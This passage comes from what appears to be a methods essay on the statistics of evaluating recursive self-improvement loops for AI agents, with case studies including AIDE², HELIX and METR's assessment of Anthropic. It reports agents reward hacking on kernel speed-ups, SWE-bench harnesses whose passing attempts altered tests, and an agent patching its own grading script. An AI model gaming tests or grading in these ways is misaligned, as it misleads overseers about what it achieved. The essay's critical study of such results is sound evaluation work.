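Tasks also come in groups, such as several bugs from one software project or several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for these groups raised the standard error for DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the 60 coding tasks come from 12 projects with five tasks each, and the gains within a project have a correlation of 0.5, the set is only as informative as 20 independent tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*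 (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

A *bootstrap* handles families and runs together by recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data:

1. Draw runs with replacement until the resample contains as many as the study did. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw task families with replacement in the same way, and keep every task and every repeated attempt within each family.
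3. Calculate the average gain, comparing the starting and improved versions on the same drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrapping over runs works poorly with few runs, because it can't produce a run more extreme than those observed. With five runs, the bootstrap interval is roughly a third narrower than the t interval, and the t interval is safer. With ten or more runs, the two intervals are closer in width.

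*RRSI* (2026) reports uncertainty from both tasks and runs for its method of evolving harnesses. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling tasks and repeats every evolution run once. The repeated runs differed by at most 1.8 points on one set of tasks and 0.6 on eight others, so the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of run. Two runs on one benchmark would be weak evidence of stability, but close agreement on nine sets is more persuasive, even if some of the sets share the same runs.

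### Repeating a system that has not changed

To measure how often their analysis shows a false gain, researchers can evaluate an unchanged system repeatedly and analyse the results as if it had improved. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, could improve by training on its own answers.

They wanted to know which problems the model had learned to solve and which it could no longer solve, since an unchanged average can hide both. They first gave the untrained model 200 math problems twice, with one answer per problem at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next word. On the second pass, the model solved six problems it had failed before and failed nine it had solved. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter a model's output. In a repeat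 of the test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for another reason: it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

Xu and colleagues then examined a popular measure of new abilities, which counts the problems that a model failed in every one of many attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. The untrained model had 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and never solved 25 of them. On a second evaluation, still without training, it solved seven of those 25, which looks like a 28% expansion of its abilities.

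All seven had exactly one correct answer in 128 attempts, so the obvious repair was to require two. That brought the false-gain rate to zero on this pair of evaluations. But the study already contained eleven evaluations of the untrained model, because every training experiment began with one. Comparing each with every other gave 110 estimates of the false-gain rate:

| Correct answers required in 128 attempts | False-gain rate, first pair | False-gain rate, all 110 comparisons |
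|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% |

One form of self-training scored 4.8% when two correct answers were required. That looks like a small real gain over the first pair's rate of zero, but the pooled rate is 5.8%, and compared with that there is no sign of a gain.

The false-gain rate is an estimate, so it needs enough repeats. With only four of their eleven evaluations, Xu and colleagues could have got a rate anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. With nine, the rate stayed within two percentage points of the value from all eleven. This agreement overstates how reliable nine evaluations are, because any nine of the eleven contain most of the data in the full set.

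Instead of using a threshold, they pooled all eleven evaluations into 1,408 attempts per problem. They then tested whether each problem's success rate was higher after training, correcting for the number of problems tested. This method found no gains when they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as the trained model. Training on answers from a stronger model produced clear gains, which shows that the test can detect them.

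These repeats measure noise in the evaluation, not in training. To measure training noise, Xu and colleagues ran the training three times. Training on the model's own majority answers changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, with an interval of −5.1 to 6.8, so three runs were too few to show whether it helps or hurts. Training on the stronger model's answers added 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, with an interval of 11.0 to 18.0, so three runs were enough to show an improvement.

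In an earlier comparison on other problems, the researchers could have pooled individual problems from two training runs and reported that two self-training methods differed, with p = 0.0076. They did not, because two runs give only two observations of how training turns out, even if they include hundreds of problems.

### When the best run is run again

Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, tested a loop around a model that detects fake medical scans. The model's weights stay frozen while, over 20 rounds, the loop adds notes about past errors and image-analysis tools that the model writes. Chen and Feng registered 49 configurations, three of which repeated an earlier one with new learning images. These are the accuracies on the 200-image main test set:

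| Configuration | First run | Reruns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 79.5% | – | – |
| Calibrated tool readings, fixed instructions | 87.0% | 76.5%, 74.5% | 79.3% |
| Proposals merged from three separate reflections | 86.5% | 81.5% | 84.0% |

The best single run did not replicate. Chen and Feng write in their introduction that this happens "often", but they reran only two configurations, and one of them failed.

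The run that scored 87.0% produced a much better detector. On 2,000 other images, that detector scored 85.4%, compared with 76.5% for the original, so a lucky test doesn't explain the improvement. The run apparently did well because it happened to learn from useful images. Its result is therefore not good evidence that the configuration reliably produces better detectors.

The evidence for the merged-reflection result is weaker than they suggest when they call it a genuine improvement of 4.5 points over no learning. An interval from two runs extends 32 points either side of the average. They also chose what to rerun after seeing which first runs did well, so the first score is probably too high. The rerun doesn't have this bias, and it beat the original detector by 2 points, or four images.

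The lucky run also distorted later experiments. Chen and Feng added eight mechanisms to that configuration, one at a time, and all eight appeared to lower its accuracy, by 1 to 24 points. But six scored above the three-run average of 79.3%. Chen and Feng warn readers about this bias. Researchers can avoid it by repeating a configuration before using it as the baseline for further ablations.

Runs with similar average accuracy can also fail in different ways. The rerun with 76.5% accuracy recognized 99% of the fakes but only 54% of the authentic scans. The one with 74.5% recognized 67% of the fakes and 82% of the authentic scans. In a hospital, the first detector would flag many authentic scans as fake, while the second would miss many fakes, so each run's report should include both error rates.

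### Many comparisons

A study with many ablations will probably find some differences by chance. If 20 components have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 64%.

Two common methods correct for this. *Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false positive. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, so it detects more. Suppose four ablations have p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by four, the next by three and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Only the first result is significant, because $3 \times 0.02 = 0.06$. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the ordered p-values with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three are significant.

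Holm's method suits a study's main claims, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for components worth testing again. Either correction has to include every comparison the researchers made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies its correction to all pairs of models before showing the results, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they planned to publish. Neither method fixes p-values calculated from the wrong unit, such as tasks when the claim is about runs.

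### What to fix in advance

Researchers can make almost any loop look successful if they choose the analysis after seeing the results. They can prevent this by publishing a dated plan before the first run. Zhang recommends borrowing from clinical trials, where researchers define what they are estimating by its population, treatment, outcome, summary measure and handling of events that interrupt the treatment. For the example coding agent, a plan might look like this:

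| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Quantity to estimate | Average gain on 60 fixed audit tasks, over new runs from the same starting agent |
| Number of runs | Five, with two evaluations of each finished agent and twenty of the starting agent |
| Stopping rule | Complete all five runs, then analyse them once |
| Exclusions | Replace a run only if an outside service failure ends it before the audit |
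| Success criterion | The 95% t interval over runs lies entirely above zero |
| Other comparisons | Three ablations, corrected by Holm's method |

The stopping rule matters because repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. If the developers test at the 5% level after five runs, and again after ten if the first test finds nothing, a loop with no effect will produce a significant result about 8% of the time. They can still plan two analyses if they use a stricter threshold, such as 2.5%, for each.

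Excluding runs has a stronger effect. If a useless loop is equally likely to gain or lose, all five of five runs will show a gain about 3% of the time. If the developers can run it six times and discard one run as faulty, they can report five gains out of five about 11% of the time. A run in which the agent breaks its own code should stay in the analysis, because that failure is part of what the loop does. The plan can score such a run by the agent's last working version.

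The success criterion should specify the unit of analysis, such as tasks or runs. Yang and Xu set a criterion in advance and met it using intervals calculated over tasks, but their three runs per method did not establish an advantage.

Researchers can plan their runs in advance and still explore. Chen and Feng registered their configurations in batches and designed later batches after seeing earlier results. The published list lets readers see that the best score came from 49 attempts and judge it accordingly.

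### When full reruns cost too much

The main objection to all this is cost. At $5,000 per run, five runs of the coding loop cost $25,000, and a comparator with the same budget doubles that. For loops that train large models, even a second run may be too expensive.

Some teams can make room for repeated runs by testing fewer ideas. The 49 runs in MedForge-RSI would have been enough to run nine configurations five times each. A broad search makes sense when the aim is to find something promising, but the team should keep part of the budget to rerun what it finds. Rerunning a few randomly chosen configurations as well as the best ones also shows how much results vary between runs of a typical configuration.

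The coding agent's developers could complete five runs of 20 candidates each for the price of one run of 100. This would test whether the loop works repeatedly at the smaller scale, but not whether the full-length loop is equally reliable. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every version from repeated runs of two methods and found that the variance between runs grew over the rounds. All runs began with the same prompt or skill, and by the last round the standard deviation between them had reached 2 to 5 points. The spread among short runs is therefore likely to be smaller than the spread among long ones.

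Researchers can save a checkpoint partway through a run, make several copies of the system and continue each copy as a separate branch. The branches show how much the later rounds vary from that point, but not how else the earlier rounds might have gone, because every branch starts with the same early edits. If variance grows evenly over 20 rounds and the final scores of full runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the final scores of branches from round 10 will have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and those from round 15 will have one of 2.0.

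Chance events early in a run can matter more than this calculation suggests. In one MedForge-RSI configuration, a harmful note from the first round led the detector to accept most fakes as authentic. A limit on new notes then blocked the corrections, and accuracy ended at 63%. Every branch from a later checkpoint would have started with that note. Branching early helps, and so does using two or three separate runs. Branches from one checkpoint count as a group in the analysis, like tasks from one family, not as independent runs.

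A team that can do only one run can limit its claim to that run, as Chen and colleagues suggest. It can still evaluate the finished agent on many fresh tasks and publish each promotion with audits at several rounds. A suitable claim would be "In one run, the loop produced an agent that solved nine more of 60 audit tasks." One run can't support the claim "The loop improves coding agents," even if the interval around the gain is very narrow.

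## Stating which parts were evaluated, with one study worked through

Few teams can afford to repeat every run and ablate every component, so most papers describe more than their authors tested. A *coverage statement* shows readers where the testing stopped. It lists each component of the system and each claim about it, and gives each one of three labels:

- *evaluated*, with the result, even if the result was inconclusive
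- *not evaluated*, with the reason
- *evaluated, evidence withheld*, with the name of whoever saw the evidence and the reason others can't

For an evaluated component, authors should add whether they tested it separately, in an ablation, or only as part of the whole.

### HELIX and the missing model update

The labels matter most for systems with several stages, because a good result at one stage can make the others look proven. Fan and Huang (2026), in *HELIX*, propose a loop with three stages. Researchers first build many harnesses for one model and test them. They then update the model by training it on logs from those tests. Finally they rebuild, which means searching again for harnesses that suit the updated model, since it may need different tools or stopping rules. The paper's full title calls this "model–harness co-evolution for recursive self-improvement". A coverage statement for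 it would look like this:

| Part | Status | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build: search for a better harness | Evaluated | 65 harnesses, one attempt each at 100 programming tasks; the best solved 52 and the existing harness 50 |
| Export of training records | Evaluated only as an output | 438 records from 200 attempts |
| Update: train the model on the records | Not evaluated | Too little data, and a need for suitable training methods |
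| Rebuild: search again for the updated model | Not evaluated | No updated model |
| Gains over several rounds | Not evaluated | No second round |

Fan and Huang write in the abstract that they "validate both sides of the co-evolution loop", although they acknowledge the missing update in their limitations section. Their evidence for the learning side is the 438 records, which show that the system can produce training data but not that training on it would improve a model.

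The harness search result doesn't show whether training on the records would help the model, do nothing or make it worse. Fan and Huang warn that a failed run can teach a model the quirks of a broken interface, and that an apparently successful run can hide a new bug. In a follow-up on SWE-bench, 411 of the harnesses' attempts solved the task, but only 205 of those left the tests unchanged and contained no stray file changes.

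The tested stage also needs a careful description. On SWE-bench, the two harnesses that led the first comparison each solved 44 of 55 tasks, the same as the existing harness. Two others, which Fan and Huang picked to study how they worked, solved 46. The abstract also mentions up to 58% more coverage, because 79 of the 100 tasks were solved by at least one of the 65 harnesses, while the existing harness solved 50. That compares 65 attempts per task with one. With ten attempts at each task, the existing harness solved 72 at least once, so extra attempts could account for most of the difference. Fan and Huang state that no single harness could achieve the score of 79.

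A title can reasonably name a long-term goal, and a tool for building harnesses is useful even if nobody has trained a model with it yet. In 30% of their main group of studies, Chen and colleagues found a wider scope than the one tested, so HELIX is not unusual. One more sentence in the abstract would have made the scope clear: "We search for better harnesses and export training data, but we do not train an updated model."

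### A complete record for AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is a good example because its developers tested it more thoroughly than most and were open about an inconclusive result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes the system as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains. It edits the program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, then returns the version it considers best. In the outer loop, a second agent, the improver, reads the earlier research agents and their grades, rewrites the code of the best one and tests the result.

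While it works, the research agent sees only a public score for each task. The outer loop takes the programs the agent returns, scores them on private data from the same tasks, and averages those scores to get the agent's grade. The loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade is the highest so far.

Srikanth and colleagues call these private scores held-out, and they are held out from the research agent. But the loop uses them to choose rewrites, so they are development scores. The split was still worthwhile, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private score had beaten the current best agent on the public score. The team recognizes that the private scores can't establish progress outside the loop, so they audited the agents on four other benchmarks.

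The middle column of the record comes from the paper. The last column lists what the paper leaves out and which claim that weakens.

| Item | Entry | Missing, and what it limits |
|---|---|---|
| What could change | The research agent's code, including its search policy, prompts, memory and choice of final answer | A list of protected files; limits trust that the grading stayed constant |
| What was fixed | The improver, the tasks, the budgets, the acceptance rule and both language models (Gemini 3 Flash for the research agent, Claude Opus 4.7 for the improver) | How the team enforced this |
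| Human role | People wrote the starting agent, the improver, the tasks and the rules; the eight-day run was autonomous | A log of interventions before and between runs; limits how much credit belongs to the loop |
| Budget | The same dollar limit per task for every agent | Total cost and a budget-matched comparator; limits the claim that the loop is a good use of money |
| Candidates | 99 proposals, of which the loop kept seven; the other 92 scored too low or had bugs | A null control; limits what the number of promotions means |
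| Development score | From 0.703 to 0.778; Weco's human-engineered agent scored 0.749 | Number of tasks, repeats per task and the noise in a grade; limits how much of the rise is real |
| Audit tasks | 10 programming contests, 22 machine learning competitions, 18 research codebases and one weather-forecasting task | Audits of five of the seven improved agents; limits the accumulation claim |
| Headline gain | Improvement over the starting agent on all four benchmarks, with standard errors | A p-value or interval for any gain; limits the precision of the product claim |
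| Other models | Gains with three models on the contests; no clear gain on the competitions with the strongest, Fable 5 | Tests with other models on the remaining benchmarks; limits the scope of the product claim |
| Reward hacking | 55% for the starting agent, 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent; 39% for the human-engineered one | Uncertainty and the number of genuine speed-ups; limits the claim of more honest behaviour |
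| Loop runs | Three complete runs, which kept seven, two and four rewrites | Audits of the final agents from the other two runs; limits the repeatability claim |
| Same-start test | Three runs per improver; average final grades of 0.780 and 0.782 | More runs, and audits of the six final agents; limits the better-improver claim |
| Ablations | None | Limits every claim about an individual component |

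The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress, so the case for real improvement has to come from the audits. The three runs kept an average of 4.3 rewrites, close to the 4.2 expected from 99 worthless proposals with independent errors. Luck alone would probably produce fewer, because many rewrites make the agent worse and some never run.

### What the audits show

Srikanth and colleagues audited three agents from the main run, along with the agent that Weco's own engineers had developed over two years. The figures after each score are standard errors:

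| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

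The product claim is well supported, because the final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, including one in a field the loop had never used. The forecasting result is the least certain of the four because it comes from three attempts at a single task.

The final agent clearly outperforms the human-engineered agent only on the programming contests. Its lead on the machine learning competitions is about as large as the standard error of the difference, and the two agents are nearly tied on the research codebases. The paper's claim that the agent "matches or exceeds" the human-engineered one is therefore accurate. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post about Weco's first announcement in July, goes further and states that AIDE² beat two years of expert tuning.

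The evidence for accumulation is mixed. Between steps 47 and 85, the agent improved clearly on the programming contests, but the changes in its scores on the other three benchmarks were smaller than their standard errors. The development score rose over the same period.

### What the p-values cover

The paper contains no p-values. Noqta gives two from the July announcement, both for MLE-Bench: p = 0.0024 for a gain of 0.053 by the agent from step 47, and p = 0.0041 for a gain of 0.042 by the final agent. Noqta doesn't say which agent these two were compared with. In the paper, they score 0.052 and 0.044 higher than the starting agent, and 0.022 and 0.014 higher than the human-engineered agent, so the p-values are almost certainly for the improvement over the starting agent.

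The p-values can't reflect variation between runs of the loop, whichever test Weco used, because both agents came from the same run. A small p-value here supports the claim that this run produced better agents. It doesn't show whether another run would do the same, and it doesn't apply to the other three benchmarks or to the comparison with the human-engineered agent.

The paper's standard errors are limited in a similar way, and on MLE-Bench they may not even account for the choice of tasks. If the standard error of 0.006 reflected differences between the 22 competitions, the agent's average percentile would vary by only about 3 points between competitions. That is implausibly little, so the standard error probably measures variation between repeated attempts at the same competitions.

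Srikanth and colleagues did complete two more runs, which is more than most studies manage. To test repeatability, they would also need to audit the final agents from those runs. They describe further runs of the loop as prohibitively expensive, but auditing agents that already exist should cost far less. Their spending limits were $5 per attempt on the contests and competitions and $15 on forecasting, so auditing one agent on those three benchmarks costs at most

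$$100 \times \$5 + 66 \times \$5 + 3 \times \$15 = \$875$$

This assumes the limits cover the cost of running the programs, as they do in the loop. FML-Bench has a limit on steps instead of dollars, so it would add an unknown amount.

### Credit for individual parts

Unlike the first agent, the final one chooses among five strategies for drafting solutions, returns to its best solution every five steps to try a different strategy, and reads a short summary of its history instead of the full log. When at least 15% of its attempts contain bugs, it adds recent error messages to its prompts. Srikanth and colleagues tested these changes together and acknowledge that they don't know which ones drive performance and which are leftovers from earlier steps.

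The reward-hacking result shows how easily an untested part can get credit. The agents had to write faster versions of *kernels*, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in a neural network. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then ran it in a real training program. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed in training or lost over half its speed-up there.

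Noqta credits the lower rate to a "three-layer defense" that the loop had built. One layer was a rule for removing suspiciously high scores. In the paper, Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule over past runs and found that it never changed which solution the agent chose. Nobody has tested the other two layers separately.

With 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the reward-hacking rates of 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered one correspond to 12 and 15 cases, a difference that chance could easily explain. The drop from the starting agent's 21 cases to the final agent's 12 is more convincing. But a kernel that isn't faster in isolation can't count as reward hacking, so an agent could also lower its rate by producing fewer speed-ups. Noqta's figures from July are different: 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the human-engineered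 one. Both sets rank the agents in the same order, but authors who revise a published result should explain what changed.

One of the changes that was kept affected the grading. The private scoring program for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a sign of good behaviour because the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. That seems fair, but the patch may also have raised the agent's grade on that task without making it a better researcher. Regrading the earlier agents with the patch would show how much of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 came from the repair. The patch doesn't raise this concern for the four outside benchmarks.

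### Did AIDE² produce a better improver?

In the main run, the improver never changed. Weco's human-engineered agent wrote all 99 proposals, and each accepted rewrite became the next agent for it to edit. Srikanth and colleagues define recursive self-improvement this way, so their title fits their definition. The main run provides no evidence for or against recursive self-improvement in the narrower sense, in which the system also gets better at improving.

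They tested the narrower meaning separately, in what they call the ignition test. Both sides started with the research agent from step 47. One side used a copy of that agent as the improver, and the other used the human-engineered agent. Each side completed three runs of 50 steps. The discovered improver's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, and the human-engineered improver's at 0.782. The discovered improver's runs approached their final level after about 20 steps, and the human-engineered improver's after about 40.

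The team rightly calls the result inconclusive and doesn't claim that either improver is better or faster. If final grades had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the 95% interval for the difference would be plus or minus 0.023, which is about 30% of the total gain in the main run. The test therefore can't establish that the improvers are equally good. The final grades are also development scores, so an audit might reveal a difference between agents that appear equal.

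Their caveat about noise applies to the whole study, because a worse agent can be promoted on one lucky grade and then become the starting point for everything after it.

A coverage statement for AIDE² needs only a few sentences:

> We used four outside benchmarks to audit the starting agent and two later agents from one run. Two further runs also raised the development score, but we did not audit their final agents. Using development scores, we compared two improvers from the same start and found no clear difference. We did not test individual components or whether gains from better improvers grow.

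This statement would help the many people who read only an abstract or a blog post, though someone who had read the whole paper closely would already know everything in it.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

AI companies also publish figures about self-improvement that rest on private tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an internal test suite that OpenAI built from real AI research tasks, including debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. OpenAI combines the results into a recursive self-improvement index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5.

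A reader can conclude that the newer model did better on OpenAI's own selection of research tasks. Without the tasks and their weights, the 16.2-point gain is much harder to interpret. If four types of task counted equally, the model could have gained 16.2 points on each, or about 65 on one and nothing on the other three. Changing the tasks or weights could also give a later model a different index score even if it were equally capable.

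OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep the tasks private, since later models could otherwise train on them. But it can publish the weights, the number of tasks and the score for each type without revealing any answers.

The index also measures something narrower than its name suggests. It compares models on research tasks, so a higher score supports a product claim about the model, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 helped to build a better successor or that GPT-5.6 will. The tasks in which one model improves another come closest to showing this. OpenAI could turn them into a same-start comparison by giving GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 the same third model to improve.

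OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) separately reports the company's judgment that no GPT-5.6 model reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This is compatible with a large rise in the index, because the index compares one model with another, while the threshold marks a level of capability. Readers can't tell from the 16.2-point rise how close the model came to the threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

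METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It had much more access than an outside reader, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

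METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports several figures, which measure different kinds of uncertainty:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
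| The same trend under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The trend with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The choice of method matters at least as much as statistical noise. The other analyses give figures as low as 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, so the 95% interval does not by itself make acceleration certain. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

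METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and describes this judgment as substantially uncertain. An ablation can't measure this effect, because nobody can rerun the same year at Anthropic without AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which leaves more complex work uncertain.

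That limit is easy to omit in a summary. AP (2026), for example, summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which covers far more than well-specified tasks.

### Reading a redacted result

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

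Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A technique that speeds up AI research is commercially valuable, and anyone worried about fast AI progress has another reason not to spread it. But the same redactions could hide evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell which kind of information was removed. They have to rely on METR, which saw the evidence and had some freedom to object.

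METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if METR reported its judgment honestly, another team might have reached a different number from the same documents.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to 2.

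Outside access also led to a partial, public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can therefore conclude that an outside team with unusual access found substantial acceleration on well-specified tasks and thought AI was probably the main cause, but considered a much smaller or larger effect possible. They can't check the 80% share or decide between rival interpretations of the hidden evidence. A coverage statement would label both the acceleration and AI's share of it "evaluated, evidence partly withheld", and would list progress on complex, loosely specified work separately as largely untested.
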